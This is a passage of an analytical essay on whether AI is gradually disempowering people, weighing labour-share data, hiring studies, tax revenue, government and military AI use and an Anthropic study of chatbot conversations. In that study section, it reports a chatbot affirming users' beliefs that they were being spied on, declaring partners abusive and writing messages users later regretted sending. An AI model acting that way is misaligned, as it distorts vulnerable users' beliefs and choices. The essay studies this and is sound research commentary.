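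Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he too used the words "a terrible idea", in his case about letting AI govern. He takes a mixed view of AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and would accept limits on how freely AI builds more AI. Mills (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its original report.

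In public, the executives reject much the same thing, and all of them sell systems that take over more and more work. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but it doesn't remove the worry about gradual disempowerment, because governing consists largely of tasks. A ministry could let AI draft a regulation, then check the responses to it, then decide individual cases under it, without anyone having voted to let AI govern.

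Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts the denials and thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and what other Anthropic leaders have said. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of people in AI safety support it. The figure is Teslo's impression, and "support" may be the wrong word for many of those people. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man building AI at a large company who expected AI to rule over people permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more.

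This resignation could help bring about disempowerment, since people rarely work to prevent what they think is inevitable. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls it a "silent consensus" and rejects it. He argued in a lecture, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment and disempowerment than it has. This is a fair point against confident predictions of fast change, but weaker evidence against slow change.

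Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that AI companies know handing over control to AI is unpopular but have no better plan, and that the only alternative at least as promising is not to build superintelligent AI. Ball thinks people can use AI to extend their own abilities and keep control of their institutions, but accepts that this could be wrong. Ball said that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors.

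## What jobs, pay and the labour share show

Governments publish good data on jobs and pay, so economists can check Dean Ball's point that AI has caused less unemployment than many people expected. Interpreting the data is harder, because profits can grow faster than wages and firms can stop hiring beginners for reasons unrelated to AI. A trend is evidence of a transition to gradual disempowerment only if it is more likely during such a transition than without one.

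### How much one reading is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the transition has begun, and then learns that the labour share has fallen. She thinks a fall was 90% likely if the transition has begun and 60% likely if it hasn't, because the share was already falling for other reasons. Out of 100 such cases, the transition would have begun in 20, and the share would fall in 18 of those and in 48 of the other 80. The transition would therefore have begun in 18 of the 66 cases with a fall, so her belief should rise only from 20% to 27%. If a fall had been just 10% likely without the transition, her belief should have risen to 69%.

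With the original numbers, she would learn more if the share didn't fall. That would happen in only 2 of the 20 cases with a transition and in 32 of the 80 without one, so her belief should drop to about 6%. Anyone who treats a falling share as a warning should find a lasting recovery very reassuring.

Several weak indicators can add up. Five independent readings like the first would raise her belief from 20% to about 65%. But a low labour share, high profits and slow pay growth are largely the same fact measured in different ways, so she shouldn't count them as three independent readings.

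Early signs that human labour is losing its value, such as fewer openings for beginners in jobs that AI can do, may appear while people still have most of their influence, although these signs usually have several possible causes. A later sign, such as a labour share of 20%, would leave much less doubt, but by then workers might have lost much of the bargaining power they needed to respond.

### The record-low labour share

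The labour share of US nonfarm businesses was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In December, the Bureau put the third-quarter figure at 52.7%, another record low.

Across the whole US economy, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year since 1929 in which employees received less than half.

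| | Nonfarm business measure | Whole-economy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| What counts as pay | Employees' pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Employees' pay and benefits only |
| What the total includes | Business output, without farms, government, nonprofits and households | All income from production in the United States |
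| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% | 49.6% |

Self-employed people complicate both measures because their income is partly pay for their work and partly profit. For the nonfarm measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Suppose a self-employed plumber makes $90,000 from 2,000 hours of work, and employees in her sector earn $30 an hour. The nonfarm measure counts $60,000 of her income as pay and the rest as income from capital, while the whole-economy measure counts none of it as pay. If she took a job doing the same work for a $90,000 salary, both shares would rise.

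In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, employees received 49.5% in 1929, 58.4% at the peak in 1970 and 56.6% in 2000. Their share was low in 1929 partly because many more Americans were self-employed farmers and shopkeepers, but that can't explain why it is so low now.

Both agencies revise their figures as better data arrive. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a preliminary nonfarm labour share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, but by June the figure was 53.7%, according to Quartz (2026).

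Revisions can also change how steep a fall looks. Based on figures published in September, the business labour share fell by about 3.3% in the year to the second quarter. By November, the fall for the same period in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series was only 1.8%. (These are percentages of the share itself, so 1.8% is about one percentage point.) The Bureau of Economic Analysis also cut its figure for 2024 from 51.9% to 51.4%, which makes the drop since then smaller. The labour share was still at a record low after these revisions.

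### A fall that began around 2001

The US labour share stayed near 63% through the late 20th century, then began a long decline in the early 2000s, according to the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026). It was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to Popular Information, and 55.3% at the start of 2025, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). Roughly three-quarters of the fall since 2000 had happened by early 2025, a little over two years after ChatGPT came out.

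The nonfarm measure of labour's share stayed at roughly 60% in the second half of the 20th century but has since fallen by more than ten points. Employees' share of gross domestic income was below 60% in every year from 1929 to 2024. Both figures count against the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that labour's share has stayed near 60% for about a century despite huge changes in technology.

The correction suggests that no economic law keeps the labour share steady, which should worry people who expect it to recover without a change in policy. But American workers have lost about a sixth of their former share, and firms and governments still plainly need them, so gradual disempowerment would require a much larger fall.

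### What else could have lowered the share

Economists have many explanations for the long decline, and their estimates overlap. Three of the best known concern tax, machinery and bargaining power.

- The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the decline comes from tax avoidance. Changes in tax law encouraged owners of medical practices, consultancies and similar firms to take what was really pay for their work as profit.
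- Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, attributed about half of the worldwide fall to cheaper machinery and computers, which led firms to use more capital and less labour.
- Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, argued that weaker unions and other losses of bargaining power could account for the whole decline in the United States.

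The estimates of a third, a half and the whole add up to far more than the fall, although they cover different periods and places. At least some of them must be too high or describe the same change in different ways. For example, a firm that can threaten to replace its workers with cheaper machines also has more power in pay negotiations. Gulf Daily News adds another cause, globalisation, which moved well-paid factory work to countries with lower wages.

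The fall in the labour share since the pandemic looks much like earlier ones. The New York Fed found that the share rose sharply when the pandemic began, then fell during the recovery, as it had around recessions before 2000. Between 2019 and 2024 the share fell within industries, as it had around the two previous recessions. A shift towards industries that pay out less of their income to workers explains almost none of the decline. This is good evidence against a sudden break caused by AI before 2025, but it can't rule out a later one because the comparison of industries ends in 2024.

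The most recent fall has a more ordinary explanation. According to Bernstein, the change in the labour share is roughly pay growth, minus inflation, minus productivity growth (growth in output per hour of work). The table applies this rule to the business figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in September.

| Year to the second quarter of | Hourly pay and benefits | Output per hour | Prices of business output | Labour share |
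|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +4.3% | +2.1% | +2.0% | +0.2% |
| 2026 | +3.5% | +2.1% | +4.7% | −3.3% |

Output per hour grew equally fast in both years, but the labour share was steady in the first and fell in the second. Most of the difference came from prices, which rose much faster than pay in the second year. If AI had replaced workers on a large scale, growth in output per hour should have sped up.

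Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports that oil drove up inflation in the spring and summer. When oil becomes more expensive, American oil producers make more money without replacing any workers. The later revision makes it uncertain exactly how much prices contributed to the fall in the labour share, but it also makes that fall smaller, which leaves less to attribute to AI.

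AI could still have lowered the share without doing anybody's job. *Workers' Share Of U.S. Income Hits 1929 Low* (Prior, 2026) quotes an investment manager who thinks inflation has come mainly from goods and the AI build-out. The companies that supply AI may also earn huge profits with few employees. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 53. A new chip company then adds 3 to output and pays its own workers 0.3. The labour share falls from 53% to 51.7%, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

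The economist Gregory Daco, whom Roytburg interviewed, thinks the productivity gains behind the fall in labour's share largely came before the AI boom, from older automation, investment and tighter cost control. He also sees no limit to how far the share could fall if profits keep concentrating in a few firms. Scheid (2026), however, attributes the decline at least partly to firms' growing use of AI. The timing supports Daco's explanation for most of the fall, though AI may have contributed modestly since 2025.

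Past causes of changes in the labour share may not be a good guide to future ones. Haver Analytics argues that AI agents, which can carry out whole tasks on their own, are already near-perfect substitutes for workers in certain occupations. If that becomes true of many more occupations, cheaper AI could lower the labour share, which cheaper machinery often did not do.

Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, objects that wages and salaries are only one part of national income, and so a poor guide to who benefits from growth. This is a fair point about living standards, since many households also receive dividends, pensions or state benefits. It is less reassuring about influence, because dividends don't give a worker the bargaining power that she gets from being able to withhold her labour in a dispute with her employer.

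### Other countries

If AI were the main cause of the fall in the US labour share, the share should also be falling in other countries where firms use AI heavily. If it is falling only in the United States, American tax law, unions or industries are more likely causes.

A review by Karabarbounis, quoted in Jayakumar's *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026), found that labour's share of income had continued to decline in the United States and other countries. The review's US figures end in 2022, so generative AI can have had little to do with the trend. In 2014, Karabarbounis and Neiman had estimated that companies' labour share had fallen by about five percentage points globally since 1975.

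However, Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) argued in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* that much of the apparent fall outside the United States came from differences in how countries record housing and self-employment. After they corrected for these differences, the share was fairly stable in most other rich countries but still fell in the United States. The UN's International Labour Organization estimates that workers' share of world income fell only from 53.0% in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024. The American fall is therefore unusually large, and even a new record low there would be weak evidence of a worldwide transition.

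### Beginners in AI-exposed jobs

National totals can hide changes in particular jobs, so researchers estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, then compare the occupations most exposed to AI with the rest. Programmers and customer service staff usually rank as highly exposed, while home health aides do not.

The best-known warning is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6–9%.

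They then compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm, to rule out causes that affected the whole firm, such as a drop in sales. Employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed; the figure was 16% in a revised version that November. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people used AI mainly to automate work rather than to help them do it. Pay had hardly changed.

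This is the strongest evidence so far that AI has reduced some kinds of hiring, because many rival explanations would affect everyone at a firm, but it isn't conclusive. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, then cut back as interest rates rose, and firms that cut back often stop recruiting beginners first. The pattern persisted when the researchers left out technology firms and computing jobs, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Some of the decline also began before most employers were using AI much.

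*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) used CVs and job adverts covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms to compare firms that were recruiting people to bring generative AI into their operations with firms that were not. Within six quarters, employment of junior staff at the recruiting firms fell by nearly 8% relative to the others, mostly because they hired fewer of them, while senior employment kept growing. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may already have been planning to reorganise.

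Danish data gave a very different result. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teachers, accountants and programmers, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Most employers encouraged chatbot use, but users saved only about 3% of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

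Denmark makes it fairly easy to hire and fire people, so strict employment law probably doesn't explain the result. The two sets of findings can both be true. If a firm keeps all its accountants but hires two trainees this year instead of four, nothing changes for its existing staff, and surveys of workers easily miss the trainees who never got a job. The Danish surveys also took place in 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots that answered questions rather than agents that could finish a long task alone.

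Broader studies have found little change in totals:

- Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with the spread of computers and the internet. The mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in the early internet years, and the change had begun before ChatGPT.
- Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in a study for Anthropic called *Labor market impacts of AI*, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. They did find tentative signs that young people were less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations.
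- Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

These results are compatible with a real effect on beginners. If young people in highly exposed jobs made up 2% of all workers, a 16% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only about 0.3%, which is too small to stand out from ordinary changes in the economy. But a fall in beginners' employment is the kind of early sign we would expect if AI first took over the simpler work that firms give them.

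### Customer support

Call centres are a good place to look for early effects because much of their work is answering questions by text or phone. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. Agents with access to it resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the gain for less experienced agents was about twice as large.

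If the number of problems stayed the same, a company could handle them with about 13% fewer agents, or keep all its agents and offer better support. The payroll data suggest that some companies have chosen to employ fewer beginners, since customer service was one of the occupations in which employment fell among young workers. The assistant had raised beginners' productivity the most, so a tool that makes people more productive doesn't necessarily protect their jobs.

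This early assistant needed a person to send each reply. An AI system that handled the whole conversation would put many more jobs at risk, so a result from the assistant is weak evidence of how large the effect will eventually be.

### Productivity, pay and total employment

If AI were replacing people on a large scale, firms should produce more per hour of human work. If AI took over 5% of working hours within two years and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by an extra 2.6% a year, more than doubling its recent growth. The increase would be smaller if the people who lost their jobs moved into less productive work.

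Productivity growth varies widely from quarter to quarter, so one strong quarter doesn't establish a trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, while total hours didn't change. A year earlier, output per hour in the whole business sector grew at a rate of 5.2%, but growth then fell to 0.6–1.6% in the next three quarters.

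Longer periods are more informative. Output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. So productivity growth has recovered from a slow decade but isn't unusually fast. Replacement on the scale of the example above would probably be visible in these figures by now, but replacement on a much smaller scale might not be.

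Pay has grown slowly. Hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter. Average hourly earnings, a narrower measure, rose by 3.0% before inflation in the year to November, and Prior notes that prices rose by more. Neither figure resembles a collapse, but pay can collapse in a particular occupation without the average falling. Bernstein points out that averages can also rise because the best-paid people got large increases.

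Job growth has almost stopped. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Over three months, though, they added an average of 47,000 a month. Prior reports that economists think 35,000 a month is enough to keep the labour market stable. Unemployment was only 4.0%, partly because some people had stopped looking for work.

The November job losses don't match what AI does best. Transport and warehousing lost 12,600 jobs and shops also cut staff, while healthcare added about 24,500. An economist quoted by Prior expects later revisions to improve the figures for shops, because holiday sales were at a record high. A single month's figures are weak evidence for or against an effect from AI.

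### Separating AI from a slump or weaker bargaining power

A recession, weaker unions and AI can all lower workers' share of income, but they should have different effects on who loses work and on what happens when the economy recovers.

| Reading | AI replaces workers | Recession | Weaker bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that shrink | Mainly jobs AI can do, even at growing firms | Mainly jobs that depend on demand, such as building | No clear link to what AI can do |
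| Output per hour | Grows faster for years, most where firms use AI heavily | Swings for a few quarters | Changes little |
| Pay | Falls behind first in exposed jobs | Grows slowly in most jobs | Lags behind productivity, most where workers have few other employers |
| After demand recovers | Firms grow without refilling exposed jobs | Firms rehire | Firms rehire, but pay still lags |

No single row is decisive. For example, a labour share that doesn't recover in good times wouldn't prove that AI was responsible. PIMCO, an investment company, notes that the share used to rise when workers became scarce, but has not properly recovered in any expansion since the late 1990s. It fell even after the pandemic, when there were two job openings for every unemployed person. This suggests that recessions aren't the whole explanation, but the pattern started long before AI could do much office work.

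Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that workers' bargaining position has weakened since the brief labour shortage during the pandemic, and quotes a JPMorgan economist who finds that the return on capital has been higher since the pandemic than before it. Both facts fit weaker bargaining power well, but they would also fit AI replacing workers. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires data on which jobs are affected.

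A stronger test would combine several rows. Suppose some insurers adopted AI for claims and their sales grew by 10% over three years. If they employed 20% fewer claims handlers by the end, while similar insurers without AI employed as many as before, neither a slump nor weak unions would be a good explanation. The case would be stronger still if the same thing happened in countries with strong unions, and if the insurers didn't refill the jobs when workers became scarce.

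Even that would prove only that AI had replaced some workers, who might find equally important work elsewhere. Strikes and resignations would show workers' influence more directly. If a fifth of an insurer's claims staff walked out and customers waited weeks for their money, the company would still need its staff. If AI systems settled every claim on time without them, the staff would have lost most of their bargaining power, even if their pay had not yet fallen.

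## What government, delegated decisions and media show

People also influence institutions as taxpayers, voters, decision-makers and audiences, and data on jobs and pay reveal little about those roles. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that cover them. In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content comes from AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI are. In politics, they would track the complexity of laws, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

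Governments publish hardly any of this regularly, so most of the evidence comes from companies and one-off studies.

| Proposed measure | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Figures for investment in AI equipment and software, but apparently no separate share in any country's accounts |
| Corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Surveys and case studies of AI use |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | Apparently no public figures |
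| AI-made content | Counts by a few companies |
| Relationships with AI | Occasional surveys and one large study of chatbot conversations |
| AI in government | Lists of AI projects in some countries |
| Effect of democratic mechanisms | Academic studies, mostly of earlier decades |

Statistics about AI can measure use, reliance or lost influence. Suppose a council has AI summarise residents' letters. The number of letters summarised measures use. The council relies on the AI to the extent that staff couldn't handle the letters if the system failed. Residents lose influence only if their letters become less likely to change the council's plans. Most of the available data measure use, which can grow a lot without anyone losing influence.

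### Taxes on work

The share of tax revenue that comes from work is a good measure of how much a government relies on workers, because a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to keep them working. Records of this share also go back decades. OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) covers all levels of government in 38 mostly rich countries. The shares below come from its averages, which include more countries in later years.

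| Share of tax revenue | 1965 | 1990 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax, social contributions and payroll taxes | 47% | 55% | 51% | 52% |
| Corporate income tax | 8% | 8% | 9% | 11% |

In the United States, personal income tax and social contributions made up 63.5% of all tax revenue in 2023, and corporate income tax 8.6%. The federal government depends even more on personal income tax and social contributions, which supplied 87% of its revenue from October 2025 through July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Corporate income tax supplied 6.5%.

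These shares overstate the role of work, because people also pay income tax on dividends, rents and pensions. A separate OECD analysis (2025) splits income tax by source in 29 countries. Pay from employment was the largest source in all of them and supplied 60–80% of the total in about half. Between 2011 and 2023 its share fell in 19 countries, usually because taxes on capital income grew faster. But revenue from taxing pay rose as a share of GDP in 18 of the 29.

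In the European Union, taxes on labour made up 51.5% of revenue in 2024, up from 51.1% the year before. The European Commission's *Tax revenue rebounds in 2024 after decade-low in 2023* (2026) attributes the growth in labour taxes to rising salaries and a strong labour market. Over the previous decade the tax mix was mostly stable, with a small shift from labour towards capital, which the European Commission (2025) attributed to higher company profits. So rich countries' governments still rely on workers for revenue about as much as they did before generative AI.

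A short-term fall in the share of government revenue from income and payroll taxes can look like a sign of disempowerment when it has another cause. These taxes made up 85.3% of US federal revenue from October 2025 to April 2026, down from 86.8% a year earlier, according to figures in the Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Revenue from them grew by 5%, and their share fell only because customs duties more than tripled. Excluding customs duties, the share rose from 88% to 90%. It is also safer to add the two taxes together than to follow either alone, because the Treasury first estimates how to divide the money withheld from pay between them and corrects the split later, as CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) explains. In 2024 the Treasury moved $34 billion from one to the other.

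If AI profits were starting to replace workers as a source of government revenue, corporate tax should be growing. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that US corporate tax fell by 24% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. A likely reason is the 2025 tax law, which lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, so the data-centre boom may be reducing corporate tax for now. Worldwide, corporate tax's share of revenue has risen from 12.4% in 2000 to 17.8%, according to Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century*, but much of that growth came before AI could do much office work.

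Ageing populations, rather than AI, could explain even a long fall in labour's share of tax revenue. RegFollower (2026) describes an OECD paper on how ageing will affect revenue from taxes on work. A fall would be more worrying if tax per person of working age fell too.

### Schools and public opinion

A government that needed educated workers less might spend less on schools. The OECD's *Education at a Glance 2025* finds that education's average share of government spending fell from 10.9% in 2015 to 10.1% in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period, so AI can't have caused the fall. Emergency pandemic spending, the cost of ageing populations and fewer children are better explanations. Inflation-adjusted spending per pupil would be a better measure in future, since it doesn't fall just because another budget grows.

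Comparing policy with public opinion gives a more direct measure of influence. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared opinion surveys with the US government's decisions on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. It found that average citizens' views had almost no separate effect after accounting for the views of rich people and interest groups. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) challenged this finding because rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals, and the rich got their way only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed.

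The study's data end two decades before ChatGPT, so they are useful as a baseline. They also show that citizens can have limited influence for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Finding out whether government responsiveness is falling would require repeating the study on the 2020s with the same method.

### Offices, parliaments and courts

AI use in government is growing quickly. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that 11 federal agencies had listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. The generative AI uses they listed rose from 32 to 282. These counts are only a rough measure of use, because a chatbot that summarises meetings and a system that helps decide benefit claims count as one use each, and agencies may simply have become better at reporting their uses.

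In lawmaking, AI mostly helps with drafting. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) mention in *Who's in Charge?* that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write speeches. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law written by ChatGPT about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it told his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it only after it passed. They had all read the text and voted on it, so the council still made the decision and he had delegated only the wording. Assistants and lawyers have long drafted laws for politicians. It would be more worrying if councillors could no longer explain what they had voted for.

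Some evidence of reliance on AI comes from the courts. In October 2025 two US federal judges told a senator that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained serious errors, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. Supervision failed, but lawyers noticed the mistakes and both judges withdrew the orders. These errors would have been harder to catch if the lawyers had relied on the same AI to check the orders.

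### Armed forces

The US military plans to use AI throughout its command system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a strategy with three parts: sensing what is happening, making sense of it, and acting. The strategy uses AI mainly in the second part, to sort incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. It also covers nuclear command and control. Defence companies already sell systems that assign tasks to drones and propose attack plans to soldiers.

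In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, an AI-enabled targeting system called Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). If ten teams had split the approvals and worked around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. People may well have made every final decision, but the pace limited how much they could check. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. It should begin work by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

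This is clear evidence that armed forces use AI and some evidence that they rely on it. The same soldiers may simply be working faster, as they did with radar and satellites. Soldiers can restrain a government by refusing orders, so a more useful figure would be how many people would have to refuse before an operation stopped. No armed force seems to publish anything like it. Fujimoto and Benz include gradual disempowerment among the risks of military AI, but think researchers still need to define these new problems formally before anyone could verify a treaty about them.

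### What people ask chatbots to decide

The best data on personal decisions come from *Who's in Charge?*, the first large study of how conversations with an AI assistant might weaken people's judgement. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the chatbot studied. The other two helped write the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave her job. Claude might wrongly convince her that she is unsuited to other work. It might lead her to care about pay and job titles when she really values creative work. Or she might send a cover letter Claude wrote even though it misses her real reasons for applying.

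Situational disempowerment is narrower than gradual disempowerment, because it concerns one person's judgement in one situation. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. A driver who can't find her way without an AI system would not be situationally disempowered, but she would have lost power under Oberman's model of dependence on an adviser.

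The researchers couldn't observe users' real values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, AI also grouped and summarised similar conversations. The last column of the table shows how often conversations contained signs that the person had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

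| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In some severe cases, Claude agreed with users that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them. In others, it declared a user's partner abusive and said the user should leave, or wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them. Users nearly always asked for this kind of help and rarely objected to the answers. Some later regretted sending what Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

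The moderate and severe cases were most common in conversations about personal matters. They made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software, which accounted for around 40% of all use. Severe cases are rare, but at the study's rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The changing mix of topics can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. New Claude models came out around June, but the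 rise took months. People may have become more willing to discuss private troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users may also have complained less about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

Users gave these conversations more thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. People do seem to notice when they regret a message, but for beliefs, the ratings give some support to Sahoo's warning that people may not notice such influence.

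Companies could make the problem worse by training AI to earn high ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which answers people will like. For each of 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, they had the model choose the best of up to 32 answers. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. So this kind of training may not encourage the behaviour much, but it doesn't discourage it either.

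The rates are rough. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so that leaves a lot of room for error. Errors matter most for rare events. About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations were rated severe for beliefs. If the AI had wrongly put one harmless conversation in 2,000 in that category, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The study probably undercounts signs of actual harm, because someone who regretted taking Claude's advice might never have come back to mention it. It also covers only one company's chatbot and analyses each conversation separately.

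The study also lacks a comparison with what people would have done without Claude. Someone who asks it "am I wrong?" might otherwise have asked a friend, who would also have taken her side. The study is therefore good evidence that some people rely on AI for personal decisions, but weaker evidence that this reduces their control over their lives.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) gave 200 people, in four groups of 50, a questionnaire about their values several times, before and after they talked to language models. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards more personal concerns. Such a short-lived change is weak evidence that people are losing influence, although someone who consults a chatbot every day might have little time to return to their earlier priorities.

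### Spending and management

There is less evidence about firms, where delegation matters more to the economic argument. An April 2026 report from a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), the report found that workers in the AI projects examined spent more time supervising automated systems and less running processes by hand, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. This change in tasks does not show that workers lost influence, because a supervisor may have more influence than the person who used to do the work.

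Whether she does depends on how well she supervises. In an August 2026 paper also reported by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who must constantly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to judge its work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding tool let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have kept control by learning to watch for trouble instead of approving every step. Programmers can test code before using it, so the same habit might be riskier in hiring or lending.

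Firms don't generally have to disclose how much their AI agents spend or how many of the agents' decisions nobody reviews. Even if they did, the figures would be hard to interpret. Suppose an AI system at a supermarket chain places 10,000 orders a month, and staff check 500 and change 50. Two years later they still check 500 but change only 5. The system may have improved, or the staff may be checking less carefully. The chain could find out by adding 20 deliberately bad orders to the 500 and counting how many the staff caught.

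### Music and web text

People now have a lot of AI-made music to choose from, but they listen to little of it. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). On peak days these make up more than half of all uploads, compared with about a tenth in January 2025. Yet they account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, with bots playing the tracks to collect royalties. If that was still true in 2026, AI music played by real listeners could be well under 1% of all streams.

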